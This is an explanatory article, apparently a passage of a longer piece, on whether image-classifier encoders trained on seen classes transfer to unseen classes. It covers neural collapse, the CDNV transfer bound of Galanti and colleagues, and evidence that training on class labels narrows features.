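# Do features learned on some classes work for unseen classes from the same distribution?

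## The question and how it is tested

Transfer to unseen classes means using a trained neural network to recognise classes that were absent from its training. A network trained on labelled photographs to distinguish sixty classes also learns to turn any photograph into a vector of numbers, called features, which often help to recognise a sixty-first class. Engineers routinely take a network that somebody else trained on a large labelled collection, leave its weights unchanged, and fit a small classifier on top for the classes they care about. Baena, Drumetz and Gripon observed in *On Transfer in Classification* (2024) that it remains largely unclear why this works. The question matters most for systems that must keep adding classes, because the network never needs retraining if its features work for all of them.

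### Encoder and head

For example, an engineer might have labels for 60 of the 100 kinds of image in a collection, with the other 40 kinds to arrive later. A network trained to classify the 60 kinds has two parts. The encoder, f, turns an image x into a vector f(x) of perhaps 512 numbers, the image's features. The head, g, usually a single linear layer, turns that vector into one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts both parts together. Afterwards, the engineer discards the 60-way head, freezes the encoder so that its weights no longer change, and builds a new head for the other 40 kinds. The first 60 kinds are called the seen classes and the other 40 the unseen classes. "Unseen" refers only to the encoder's training, since the new head still needs labelled examples of the 40 kinds.

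The simplest such head is the nearest-centre classifier. For each new class c, it averages the feature vectors of the labelled examples to get a centre μ_c, then assigns an image x to the class with the smallest distance ‖f(x) − μ_c‖. It learns nothing beyond these averages, so it can be used with only one labelled image per class. The method works only if the encoder already places images of each new class close together and away from other classes.

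A linear probe is a less demanding test of the encoder than the nearest-centre rule. It learns a weight vector w_c and an offset b_c for each class and picks the class with the largest w_c·f(x) + b_c. It can therefore give little weight to directions of the feature space in which images of one class differ for irrelevant reasons, such as lighting, whereas the nearest-centre rule counts every direction equally. However, the probe needs more labelled examples. If an encoder does well under a probe but badly under the nearest-centre rule, the useful information is present in its features but poorly arranged.

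### New images and new classes

A classifier trained on 60 of 100 classes is usually said to "generalise" if it correctly labels new images of those 60. Telling the other 40 apart is a further step, because the encoder was never trained to separate them from one another. *Function Encoders* (2025) uses CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with 90 classes seen in training and 10 held out. It treats new images of the 90 and images of the 10 as different types of transfer.

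*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) found that the usual performance measures on seen classes only weakly predicted linear-probe accuracy on unseen classes. The researchers trained many networks on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, until each scored above 99 per cent on its training images and between 88 and 95 per cent on new images of the same classes. They then froze the encoders and fitted linear probes on a different dataset with no classes in common. The narrow range of scores may explain some of the weakness of the prediction, and the second dataset changed the images as well as the classes.

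Leroy, Buisson and Joly (2022), in *How does the degree of novelty impacts semi-supervised representation learning*, ran both tests inside one dataset. They trained an ordinary classifier on a random half of the CIFAR-100 classes, then used its features, without a head, to search the test images for the nearest neighbours of a query. Their score is the share of correct hits when the search returns as many images as the query's class contains. It was 33.3 per cent for queries from seen classes and 15.4 per cent for queries from unseen ones, compared with about 1 per cent for guessing, so the features carried over partly to unseen classes.

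### What "the same distribution" can mean

The strictest reading of the question treats the classes themselves as random draws. In *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers*, Galanti, György and Hutter (2022) assume that seen and unseen classes are drawn independently from the same distribution over possible classes, or class population. They define an encoder's transfer error as the expected error of the nearest-centre classifier on tasks made of newly drawn classes. In the running example, this corresponds to choosing 60 of the 100 classes at random for training. These draws are not quite independent because the pool is finite, but the only systematic difference between the 60 and the other 40 is still that the encoder was trained on the 60. One can therefore reason from a sample of classes to new classes much as one reasons from a sample of images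 to new images.

A looser reading of "the same distribution" takes all the classes from one dataset but divides them by theme. *Meta-Learning for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification* (Ren, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2018) introduced a benchmark of this kind, tieredImageNet, drawn from ImageNet, a large photograph collection widely used for training. It groups 608 classes into 34 broad categories and puts 20 whole categories into training, 6 into validation and 8 into testing. This keeps all musical instruments on one side of the split, whereas the older and smaller miniImageNet has "pipe organ" among its seen classes and "electric guitar" among its unseen ones. The same choice arises with protein data, where *Do Vision CIL Methods Transfer to Protein?* (2026) compares sequences of protein classes that follow the top-level enzyme categories with sequences that shuffle them.

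On the loosest reading of "same distribution", the seen and unseen classes share only the style of their images. For example, an encoder trained on photographs of cars can also take photographs of birds as input. In *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of transfer among cars, birds, household products and clothes.

The answer can depend on which reading of the question is meant, even for the same method and dataset. When Leroy and colleagues split CIFAR-100 by theme instead of at random, the score on seen classes rose to 39.8 per cent and the score on unseen classes fell to 7.9 per cent, though the two splits also leave different classes to be recognised, and some sets are harder than others. A theory by Yoo and colleagues could explain such a fall. They analyse a two-layer network after a single training step and show that its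 features are approximately its initial random features plus a learned component. That component depends on a new input x only through products β·x, where each β points along the difference between the average inputs of two seen classes. If x is at right angles to every β, training adds nothing to its random features. Real networks have more layers and take many more training steps, so this is a simplified account, but it suggests why a guarantee for randomly drawn classes need not extend to a themed split, and why features learned on cars could fail on birds without refuting that guarantee.

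Even when classes are split at random into seen and unseen, a single split can give a misleading result. Baena and colleagues trained linear classifiers on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, using features from a pretrained encoder, and counted how many other pairs each classifier also separated. The airplane-bird classifier separated the most and the dog-cat classifier the fewest. A careful test therefore averages over several choices of seen classes.

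### Three encoders and the transfer gap

Suppose the frozen encoder reaches 60 per cent on the 40 unseen classes. That figure means little until two other encoders of the same architecture have gone through the same test. One keeps its random starting weights and never trains. The other trains on all 100 classes, including the 40. All three then get the same type of head, fitted to the same labelled examples, and face the same fresh images, which none of them used in training. Writing A for accuracy on the 40 classes,

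transfer gap = A(trained on all classes) − A(trained on seen classes).

In a hypothetical example, the random encoder scores 30 per cent, the one trained on seen classes 60 and the one trained on all classes 70. The transfer gap is then 10 points, and training on the seen classes gains 30 of the 40 points gained by training on all classes. If the random encoder had scored 55, the gap would still be 10 points, but training on the seen classes would have gained only 5 points out of 15. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) recommends comparing probes in general with both a baseline below and a "skyline" above.

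Without the random encoder, one may credit training for performance that comes from the architecture and the head alone. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that a linear readout can recover almost any reasonably smooth quantity from enough random features. In the paper's simulation, an untrained network about 100 units wide gave near-perfect readings. The random encoder must therefore have as many features as the trained one, or it will look worse than it should. The effect also appears in applied work, such as *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), where linear probes for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on a trained molecule-designing network and 0.581 on an untrained copy.

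Training on seen classes can even make an encoder worse on unseen ones. Ren and colleagues compared encoders on tasks with five unseen classes and one labelled image of each, where guessing gives 20 per cent. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, an untrained encoder reached 59.6 per cent, while one trained as an ordinary classifier on the seen characters reached 52.5. On miniImageNet, training helped as expected, with 24.0 per cent for the untrained encoder and 32.9 for the trained one. The seen Omniglot characters do hold information useful for new ones. A prototypical network, whose encoder is trained on the seen classes through small nearest-centre classification tasks, scored 94.6 per cent on the same Omniglot test, so the ordinary classifier's low score came from how it learned from those classes.

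Without an encoder trained on all classes for comparison, a low score on unseen classes is hard to interpret, because the classes may be hard for any encoder or the labelled examples too few for any head. Leroy and colleagues report no such encoder, so it is unclear how much of the drop from 33.3 to 15.4 per cent is a transfer gap. The score on seen classes can roughly substitute for the missing encoder's score if the classes were split at random, since the two groups should then be about equally hard on average, but not if they were split by theme.

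Kim and Han (2023), in *On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma of Class-Incremental Learning*, supply the upper reference. They trained separate encoders on 500, 600 and so on up to all 1,000 ImageNet classes, froze each one, and fitted a new head on the full training data for all 1,000. Accuracy rose almost in a straight line as classes were added to the encoder's training, and accuracy on any given hundred classes jumped when that hundred was added. Only the encoder differs between runs, so the jump must come from it. However, an encoder trained on more classes has also trained on more images, so part of any gap may reflect the amount of data. A stricter test would also hold the number of images constant.

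### Two common test formats

In a k-way n-shot task, a head must tell k classes apart after seeing n labelled examples of each. For a 5-way 1-shot test in the running example, the tester draws five of the 40 unseen kinds, gives the head one labelled image of each, scores it on fresh images of the same five, and repeats this many times with new draws. Scores for different k are not directly comparable, because guessing gives an accuracy of 1/k. Accuracy also depends on which classes are drawn. On miniImageNet's unseen classes, Baena and colleagues found that average 2-way 1-shot accuracy was 94 per cent on the pairs their method picked out as easy and 86 per cent on those it picked out as hard, such as crab and ant.

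Class-incremental learning presents classes in successive tasks. After each task, the system must choose among all the classes so far without being told which task an image belongs to. The running example might start with the 60 kinds and add the others ten at a time. If the encoder keeps training, it tends to get worse at recognizing earlier classes, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A frozen encoder avoids this because its weights don't change. Protocols differ in how many classes the encoder sees before it can be frozen. *TAP* (2026) uses two common protocols. One divides the classes into ten equal tasks, and the other starts with half the classes and adds the rest in five equal portions.

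Studies usually use joint training on all classes at once as the upper reference and naive fine-tuning as the lower one, as the latter is used in *Do Vision CIL Methods Transfer to Protein?*. Naive fine-tuning shows how bad forgetting can get, but not how well an untrained encoder would perform. Without that comparison, a method can look more effective than it is. In *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024), a fixed random transformation of the pixels with a simple head beat the best method that kept training its encoder on a single pass through the data.

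*Data-Free Reservoir Features for Efficient Long-Horizon Cold-Start Continual Learning* (Jučas and Pan, 2026) uses a head that stores only running counts and sums of features, so it is identical whether the classes arrive in sequence or all together. With such a head on a frozen encoder, none of the remaining shortfall relative to joint training comes from the order of the tasks.

An average over all classes can hide failure on the newest ones. *PASS++* (2024) describes an earlier method that had a notable average on CIFAR-100 but scored only 44.3 per cent on the five classes of the final task. A method that kept updating its encoder scored 78.8 per cent on those classes.

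### Three views

Researchers disagree about what such tests will show. Some think training on many classes is enough for the features to work on unseen ones. They expect an encoder that clusters each training class tightly around its mean, as happens late in training in a state called neural collapse, to do much the same for new classes from the same distribution.

A second view is that training on class labels produces features that are too narrow. Training favours features that separate the seen classes, so the model may not learn the distinctions needed to tell new classes apart.

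The third view is that most of the transfer comes from generic features, which depend little on the classes the encoder was trained on and may partly exist before any training.

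## First view: seeing many classes is enough

This view rests on a sampling argument. Suppose an encoder maps the images of each seen class to a tight cluster, far from the other clusters. If the seen classes are a large random sample from a population of classes, most other classes in that population should form tight clusters too, and a few labelled images are then enough to locate a new cluster. Galanti and colleagues formalized this argument in a theorem that bounds the transfer error on newly drawn classes.

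The comparison with polling fails in one respect, because a pollster writes the questions before knowing who will answer them, whereas training fits the encoder to the seen classes. The encoder will usually cluster those classes better than unseen ones, and most of the proof is devoted to bounding this difference.

### Neural collapse

Ordinary training tends to produce such clusters. Papyan and colleagues described this pattern, called neural collapse, in 2020. As a classifier trains, the features of the training images in each class gather around the class mean, until their spread is tiny compared with the distances between means. The means, measured from their common average, approach equal lengths and equal distances from one another, as far apart as geometry permits. Three means form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. The weight vectors of the head line up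 with these means, so the head comes to make the same decisions as a nearest-centre classifier.

The collapse described above concerns the training images of the seen classes. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, argued that it extends to new images of those classes, and also to classes the network never saw, if the network trains on many classes with many images of each. That would explain why a simple head on a frozen encoder can work with so few labelled examples. It also fits earlier experiments by Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in which encoders with tighter class clusters did better on few-shot tasks.

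### Measuring how tight the clusters are

The spread of a cluster matters only in relation to the gap between clusters. Multiplying every feature by ten makes both ten times larger and changes none of a nearest-centre classifier's decisions. Galanti and colleagues therefore work with a ratio, the class-distance normalized variance or CDNV:

V(i, j) = Var(i) / ‖μ_i − μ_j‖²

Here μ_i is the mean feature vector of class i, and Var(i) is the average squared distance of the class's feature vectors from that mean. If Var(i) is 4 and the two means are 10 apart, V(i, j) is 4/100, or 0.04. The ratio depends on the order of the classes. If class j has a variance of 16, V(j, i) is 0.16, because images of class j can more easily fall near class i than the reverse. The 2021 paper averaged the two directions, which gives 0.10 here.

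A small CDNV helps because it limits the share of images whose features land closer to another class's mean than to their own. An image of class i can land closer to μ_j than to μ_i only if its features lie at least 5 units from μ_i, half the gap between the two means. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far from its mean, caps the share of such images at the variance divided by 5², or 4/25 = 16 per cent. In general the limit is four times the CDNV. It holds for clusters of any shape, and for most shapes the true error is far lower.

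In practice, the classifier has only an estimate of each mean. With a variance of 4, a centre computed from one labelled image is typically about 2 units from the true mean, and a centre computed from five is about 0.9 units away. Both errors are small compared with a gap of 10. *Why Pretrained Classifiers Work So Well in Few-Shot Learning* (Galanti, 2026) explains that the labelled examples only locate the new centres and don't change the features.

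### The proof, step by step

Let L be the number of seen classes and m the number of training images in each. The test is a k-way n-shot task on newly drawn classes.

The proof begins by reducing the k-class problem to pairs of classes. A nearest-centre classifier errs on an image only if at least one of the k − 1 wrong centres is closer than the right one. The probability of this is at most the sum of the probabilities for each wrong centre. Since all the classes come from the same population, these probabilities are equal on average, so the transfer error is at most (k − 1) times the expected error on a random pair. For example, if the expected error on a pair is 2 per cent, the expected error on a 5-way task is at most 8 per cent.

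Galanti and colleagues then replace the count of mistakes on a pair with a smoother score. An image scores 1 if it is closer to the wrong centre, 0 if it is closer to the right one by more than a margin Δ, and something in between otherwise. With a margin of 2, an image that lies 3 units from its own centre and 4 from the wrong one scores 0.5, even though the classifier gets it right. The average score, or soft error, is never lower than the true error rate. Unlike a count of mistakes, it can't jump when the features change slightly, which the statistical tools in the rest of the proof require.

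Now comes the passage from the seen classes to the population, where each class counts as a single data point. Sixty seen classes form 3,540 ordered pairs, and the average soft error over those pairs is an estimate of the soft error on a random pair from the population. The pairs are far from independent, because each class appears in 118 of them. Swapping one class for another can therefore move the average by up to about 2/L, so the estimate is roughly as reliable as one based on L independent observations, and much less reliable than one based on L². Using a result by Maurer and Pontil (2019) for averages of this kind, Galanti and colleagues show that the population value exceeds the estimate by at most an amount that grows, apart from logarithms, in proportion to

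C(f)·B / (Δ·√L)

Halving this amount requires four times as many seen classes. B is the length of the longest possible input. C(f) measures the encoder's complexity as the product of the sizes of its weight matrices. This product limits how far the encoder can separate two similar inputs.

The bound includes the complexity term C(f) because training chose the encoder using the seen classes. The bound must hold for every encoder that training might have chosen, including one that suits those 60 classes and no others. An encoder that had memorised each training image's class could also produce perfect clusters. For the theorem to be correct, such an encoder must have a large C(f) relative to the gaps between its clusters, which makes the bound too weak to guarantee anything about new classes.

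The engineer has only m training images of each seen class, so the proof also has to extend from those images to the class's full distribution. By a similar argument, the soft error on a pair of seen classes is at most about four times its value on the training images, plus an amount proportional to C(f)·B·(2n + 4)² / (Δ·√m). This amount grows with n, the number of labelled images per class, even though more labelled images should make a task easier. The factor (2n + 4)² is 36 for one labelled image per class and 196 for five. Galanti and colleagues think this growth is probably an artefact of their method. The theorem also requires n to be no larger than √m, so n can be at most 24 when each class has 600 training images.

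That leaves the soft error on the training images, which the proof bounds with the CDNV. The calculation resembles the one that gave 16 per cent above, with larger constants to allow for the margin and for centres estimated from only n images. If Δ is at most a tenth of the gap between the two means, the soft error for images of class i against class j is at most

12·(1 + 1/n)·V(i, j) + (100/n)·(V(i, j) + V(j, i))

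To finish, the proof sets the margin at a fixed fraction of Λ, the smallest distance between any two seen-class means on the training images. Leaving out a factor barely above one and some negligible terms, the result is

transfer error ≤ (k − 1)·(48 + 848/n)·(average CDNV of the seen classes) + class term + image term

The class term shrinks as 1/√L and the image term as 1/√m. Both are proportional to C(f)·B/Λ. The bound holds with high probability over the draw of the seen classes and their training images.

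### Why the 2021 argument failed

The 2021 argument used the same steps in a different order. It first generalized the CDNV from the seen classes to the population, then converted the expected CDNV of two new classes into an error rate. But the CDNV divides by the squared distance between two class means, so it can be enormous for a single pair of nearly identical classes, and its expected value over the population can be infinite even when the classifier rarely errs.

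For example, imagine infinitely many classes whose means are spread evenly along a line 100 units long, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Only about 2 per cent of random pairs have means within 1 unit of each other, and a nearest-centre classifier almost never confuses the other 98 per cent. Its average error over random pairs is therefore at most about 1 per cent. Yet the expected CDNV is infinite, because as the gap between two means shrinks, the CDNV grows faster than such pairs become rare.

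If a population has infinitely many classes and the encoder's outputs stay within a bounded region, some class means must lie close together. The problem can remain with finitely many classes, because the old bound depended on the smallest gap between two classes under any encoder in the family. That gap is zero if the family includes an encoder that sends every image to the same point. In *Improved Generalization Bounds for Transfer Learning via Neural Collapse*, Galanti, György and Hutter (2022) conceded that the first analysis relied on "several unrealistic assumptions".

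The later proof avoids the infinity by using the soft error, which never exceeds 1, to go from the seen classes to the population. Two classes with identical means then add at most 1 to the sum being averaged for each ordering of the pair. The proof uses the CDNV only at the end, for a finite list of seen classes whose means the engineer can measure.

Crowding still affects the final bound through Λ. If the encoder barely separates two of the seen classes, Λ is close to zero and both the class term and the image term become very large. Adding seen classes shrinks the class term only if Λ falls more slowly than 1/√L. Galanti and colleagues tracked Λ in a wide ResNet, a standard type of image network, and found that it tended to increase during training. The smallest gap between unseen classes tended to increase with the number of seen classes, which gives the argument some support.

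### What the constants amount to

The constants in the theorem are large. V(i, j) and V(j, i) have the same average over all ordered pairs of seen classes, so the last step of the proof gives a factor of 12 + 212/n. Going from training images to class distributions multiplies this by four, which gives 48 + 848/n, or about 218 with five labelled images per class (n = 5). A 5-way task multiplies it by another four, so the first part of the bound is about 870 times the average CDNV.

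Guessing on a 5-way task gives an error of 80 per cent, so the bound can improve on guessing only if the average CDNV is below 0.8/870, or about 0.0009. The distance from an image to its own class mean would typically have to be at most about 3 per cent of the distance to the next class mean. In the example with a CDNV of 0.04, the simple calculation gave an error of at most 16 per cent on a pair, but this bound is nearly 3,500 per cent. With one labelled image per class, the multiplier rises from 870 to about 3,600, and the CDNV must be below roughly 0.0002.

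The class term is a bigger obstacle. No feature vector can be longer than C(f)·B, so two class means can be at most twice that distance apart, and C(f)·B/Λ is always at least one half. Even when this ratio is one half, the constants in the proof give a class term of more than 25,000 for a ten-layer encoder with 256 features, trained on 64 classes and tested on 5-way tasks. The term must be below 1 to be useful, which would take more than 250 billion seen classes. Perfect collapse would not reduce it, since it doesn't depend on the CDNV.

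Galanti and colleagues still call their result the first transfer bound, to their knowledge, that is non-vacuous in the few-shot setting, though they also describe such bounds as "typically loose". Both descriptions can hold because the first is about the bound's limit. Even with n fixed at 1, the bound goes to zero if the numbers of seen classes and training images grow, the average CDNV shrinks to zero, and C(f)·B/Λ does not grow too quickly. Earlier theories needed enough labelled examples from the new task to fit a classifier on the features, so they gave only weak guarantees when n was 1 or 5. For a real network with a known number of classes, the new bound on the error is still far above 100 per cent, and Galanti and colleagues offer it as a "proof of concept".

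Galanti takes a similar position in the 2026 account, saying that the bound's value is conceptual and that good transfer does not require exact collapse. The account lists the paper as a 2026 publication in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, but the paper was not among the 244 in JMLR's *Volume 27* (2026) as of late November. The account's simplified bound has the same form as before, including the awkward growth with n.

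### When wide clusters are harmless

The bound is loose partly because the CDNV can be large even when a nearest-centre classifier makes no mistakes. Galanti and colleagues give an example with two classes whose features lie on circles. Suppose each circle has radius 5 and the centres are 20 apart. Every image's features are at least 15 from the wrong centre and exactly 5 from their own, so a classifier that uses the true centres is always right. Yet the CDNV is 25/400, or about 0.06, which makes the first part of the bound more than 50.

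A second version of the theorem handles such cases by counting the training images that come too close to the wrong centre. The circle example has no such images. The CDNV remains in the formula, but if the seen-class means are about equally far apart, its contribution shrinks with the square of the number of labelled examples. However, the class and image terms are larger than in the first version.

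The direction of the spread also matters. Suppose two means are 10 apart and each class has a variance of 100, so the CDNV is 1 and a typical image is as far from its own mean as the two means are from each other. A classifier that knew the means would still almost never err if the encoder had 256 features and the clusters were round, with the variance divided equally among all directions. The variance along the line joining the means would then be only 100/256, giving a standard deviation of about 0.6, and an image would have to stray eight standard deviations along that line to reach the halfway point. For this reason, the CDNV part of the bound is smaller in a third version of the theorem, which applies to spherically symmetric clusters. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti, 2026) gives a newer bound based only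 on the spread along class-separating directions.

Real clusters are rarely round. If most of the variance lay along the line between the class means, a CDNV of 1 would mean frequent errors. A high CDNV therefore does not determine the accuracy on unseen classes, but a very low one guarantees that a nearest-centre classifier will separate the classes well, whatever the clusters' shape.

### What independent classes buy

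The theorem assumes that the seen and unseen classes are drawn independently from one population. Galanti calls this assumption modest in one respect, since nobody has to know the population or write down a formula for it. But if the unseen classes come from a different population, the average over seen-class pairs estimates the wrong quantity, and adding more seen classes won't correct the error.

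Because classes are the data points, extra images cannot replace extra classes. A collection of 36,000 images in 60 classes provides only 60 data points for predicting how new classes will behave. More images per class make the estimate of each seen class more accurate but do not change the class term. Galanti gives the example of a dataset in which each class consists of identical copies of one image. Adding more copies would provide no information about new classes.

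The guarantee also covers only the average error over random tasks. Even if the bound were tight, the error on one particular task, such as telling apart five similar kinds of bird, could be high. This matters more for an engineer who must add 40 specific classes than for someone who runs a benchmark with hundreds of random tasks.

The theorem covers any encoder of the right type with a small C(f)·B/Λ and a small average CDNV on the seen classes, no matter how the encoder was trained. Neural collapse is the reason to expect a small CDNV after ordinary training, but the theorem doesn't show that training on class labels is the best way to get one.

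### The experiments

Galanti and colleagues tested how far collapse extends to unseen classes in practice. They trained wide ResNets, which have shortcut connections between layers, and convolutional networks without them. They trained on 5 to 64 classes and averaged the results over 20 random starting points. After freezing each encoder, they drew 100 random 5-way tasks from the unseen classes. For each task, they fitted a new head on a few labelled images per class and scored it on 100 other images per class.

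They used four datasets. miniImageNet has 64 classes for training and 20 for testing. CIFAR-FS splits the CIFAR-100 classes at random, also with 64 for training and 20 for testing. FC-100 uses the same CIFAR-100 images but keeps each broad category together, with 60 classes from 12 categories for training and 20 classes from 4 other categories for testing. EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, is split at random into 35 training classes and 12 test classes.

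The CDNV on the seen classes fell during training, both for the training images and for new images of the same classes. It tended to be larger when there were more seen classes, which the researchers attribute to the harder training task. On the unseen classes, the CDNV instead fell as the number of seen classes increased, and few-shot accuracy rose consistently. Encoders trained on only a handful of classes thus tended to have the tightest clusters for seen classes but the loosest for unseen ones, so a low CDNV on the seen classes is a poor guide to transfer unless the number of seen classes is also taken into account. The theorem allows for this because its class term is largest when there are few seen classes.

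The trend supports the first view, but the values are much less favourable. Except on EMNIST, the CDNV on unseen classes was large compared with that on seen classes, and it mostly levelled off above 1. The paper attributes this to the small number of seen classes. The theorem gives a guarantee for a 5-way 5-shot task only if the average CDNV on the seen classes is below about 0.001.

Accuracy was still well above guessing and competitive with methods designed for few-shot learning. The wide ResNet reached about 72 to 75 per cent on 5-way 5-shot tasks from miniImageNet, depending on the training schedule, where guessing gives 20. If the CDNV was above 1, the unseen classes had not strictly collapsed, so something else must have kept them apart. Perhaps the features within each class varied mostly in directions that matter little for telling the classes apart. Ridge regression may also have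 helped. The theorem concerns nearest-centre classifiers, but the experiments used this linear head, which can give less weight to noisy directions. The networks also used batch normalisation, which rescales the features between layers and is not part of the networks the theorem covers.

Comparing results on CIFAR-FS and FC-100 gives a rough idea of how much the independence assumption matters, since both use the same images but CIFAR-FS splits the classes at random while FC-100 splits them by broad category. On 5-way 5-shot tasks, the best version of the wide ResNet scored 82.9 per cent on CIFAR-FS and 56.9 per cent on FC-100. Part of the drop may come from harder test classes, as with the themed split of Leroy and colleagues, since the 20 unseen classes of FC-100 belong to only four categories.

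Adding seen classes normally adds training images too, the same complication as in Kim and Han's ImageNet experiment. The experiments also lack an encoder trained on all the classes, so they don't measure the transfer gap. Accuracy and CDNV on unseen classes changed together, as the first view predicts, but a better encoder could improve both without one causing the other.

The timing of the best results is harder to explain with the first view. In runs with 64 seen classes and a learning rate that dropped in stages, few-shot accuracy peaked at about 16,000 training steps on CIFAR-FS and 20,000 on miniImageNet, shortly after the first drop and about a third of the way through training. The CDNV on unseen classes was lowest around the same time. The CDNV then rose slightly and accuracy slipped, which the researchers interpret as overfitting to the seen images and classes.

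Their remedy was to stop early and keep whichever network from the first 60 passes through the data did best on new images of the seen classes. On miniImageNet this raised 5-shot accuracy from 72.4 to 74.7 per cent. Training to the end lowered accuracy only slightly in these experiments, but the drop came late in training, when tighter clusters should help according to the first view. Other researchers argue that collapse itself can harm transfer.

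## Second view: class labels teach features that are too narrow

Training doesn't reward an encoder for representing differences that don't help separate the seen classes, such as colour when every seen class comes in all colours. These differences can even make classification harder for the head. According to the second view, the encoder therefore loses more of the information needed to tell new classes apart as it gets better at separating the seen ones. That could explain why few-shot accuracy declines late in training in the experiments of Galanti and colleagues.

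Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) give an extreme example in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*. Suppose an encoder learns only to separate animals from objects, and each group contains five kinds of image. If neural collapse were complete even for new images, the encoder would map every image to one of two points. No head could then tell the five kinds of animal apart, and accuracy on the ten kinds could not exceed 20 per cent. The encoders tested in the paper, on five image datasets, did not collapse this completely. The features of new images were still clearly spread around their class means after the training loss had fallen almost to zero.

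### Shape and colour

A milder case has two features, one for shape and one for colour. The seen classes are round things and square things, and the unseen classes are red things and blue things. Before training, the mean colour features of red and blue things are 2 apart, and individual images vary around each mean with a standard deviation of 0.5. A head that puts its boundary halfway between the means misclassifies an image if its colour feature is more than 1 (two standard deviations) from its class mean in the direction of the other class. If the variation is normally distributed, this happens to about 2 per cent of images.

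Training on round against square then shrinks the colour difference from 2 to 0.2, because colour is useless for the task. If the scatter stays at 0.5, each mean is only 0.1 from the boundary, a fifth of a standard deviation, and the error rises to about 42 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The encoder still responds to colour, but the difference is now small relative to the scatter, so extra labelled images won't make the head more accurate.

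All of this depends on the noise staying the same size. If training divides the whole colour feature by ten, the scatter also falls to 0.05, the boundary is again two standard deviations from each mean, and the error is still 2 per cent. A linear head can undo the change by multiplying the feature by ten. Xu and Liu (2023), in *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, give the general rule that the lowest loss a linear probe can reach stays the same under any invertible linear change of the features. Strictly, this requires that nothing penalises large weights in the head. Tight clusters therefore don't prove that information was lost. Information is lost if the useful differences shrink more than the noise around them, or if they shrink to zero.

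The nearest-centre classifier can fail even when the noise shrinks equally, because it can't rescale features. Suppose shape has a standard deviation of 1 within both the red and the blue class. With one labelled image per class, the two centres will typically differ by about 1 in shape, purely by chance, and by only 0.2 in colour. The classifier will therefore sort new images mostly by shape and do little better than guessing. With many labelled images per class, the chance difference in shape would average out.

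Xu and Liu also examined which kind of shrinking happens in a ResNet-50 (a standard 50-layer image network) trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The spread within classes fell steadily during training along the directions in which the seen-class means differ, but it kept growing in all other directions. This makes sense because the head can give no weight to those other directions, and the loss then does not directly reduce the spread along them. So a feature like colour may remain in a network with more features than seen classes, but finding out whether it does requires a test on new classes.

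### Supervision collapse

Doersch, Gupta and Zisserman (2020) ran such a test in *CrossTransformers* using Meta-Dataset, a benchmark of few-shot tasks that uses 712 ImageNet classes for training and tests on other ImageNet classes and nine further datasets. Prototypical networks reached around 50 per cent accuracy on held-out ImageNet classes, where guessing gives roughly 5 per cent. An equivalent classifier trained on those held-out classes reached about 84 per cent. The 34-point difference resembles a transfer gap, but the better classifier was trained only on the held-out classes, not on all classes.

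To find out what had gone wrong, Doersch and colleagues took images from unseen classes and looked up their nearest neighbours among both seen and unseen classes. Only 5 per cent of the neighbours came from the right class, partly because they could also come from hundreds of seen classes. But many of an image's neighbours came from the same wrong seen class. For one screw, these were buckeyes (large tree nuts), shown both singly and in a pile. For a bassoon, they were letter openers. Doersch and colleagues suggest that the network had learned image patterns that signal one seen class and had dropped whatever else the images might have in common. They call this supervision collapse.

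*LAVA* (2022) repeats the exercise with a vision transformer, a newer type of network, trained on the same 712 classes. The network grouped a clip-art Mona Lisa with book jackets and a clip-art wheel with domes. These hand-picked examples illustrate the idea but can't show how often this happens.

### Better on seen classes, worse on others

The most data comes from *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020). Kornblith, Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine different losses, eight networks for each, then froze the encoders and fitted linear probes on eight other datasets. They also measured how well the encoders separated the ImageNet classes, using a score equal to one minus the ratio of the average distance between images of the same class to the average distance between all images. The score is 0 if the classes are completely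 mixed and 1 if every class has shrunk to a point.

| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Probe: food | Probe: CIFAR-100 | Probe: cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (the usual loss) | 77.0 | 0.35 | 74.6 | 76.9 | 60.3 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.42 | 72.7 | 75.2 | 54.8 |
| Logit penalty | 77.7 | 0.60 | 68.1 | 72.3 | 48.3 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.64 | 62.0 | 71.3 | 36.7 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.85 | 39.8 | 56.3 | 15.3 |

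The usual loss gave the lowest accuracy on ImageNet but the best features for most of the other datasets. Across the nine losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average probe accuracy was −0.93.

The nine losses differ in many ways, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied only the temperature in one of them, cosine softmax. This loss scores a class by the cosine of the angle between an image's features and the class's weights, divided by the temperature. At a temperature of 0.01, a lead of 0.05 in the cosine makes the right class about 150 times as probable as another class. At 0.08, the same lead makes it less than twice as probable, so training has to push the classes much further apart. As the temperature rose from 0.04 to 0.08, ImageNet accuracy stayed at about 77.6 per cent, while probe accuracy on cars fell from 45.1 to 25.7 per cent. This is the study's best evidence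 for the second view, because the encoders were equally good on the seen classes but differed greatly on the others.

The more separated features were still useful for the ImageNet classes. When Kornblith and colleagues discarded the ImageNet head and relearned it from 40,000 fresh ImageNet images, encoders with greater class separation did better, and those trained with the usual loss did worst. They describe the encoders with greater separation as overfitted to the training classes rather than the training images. Results on a dataset of pet photographs fit this account. Features with slightly more separation did slightly better there, and 25 of the dataset's 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes.

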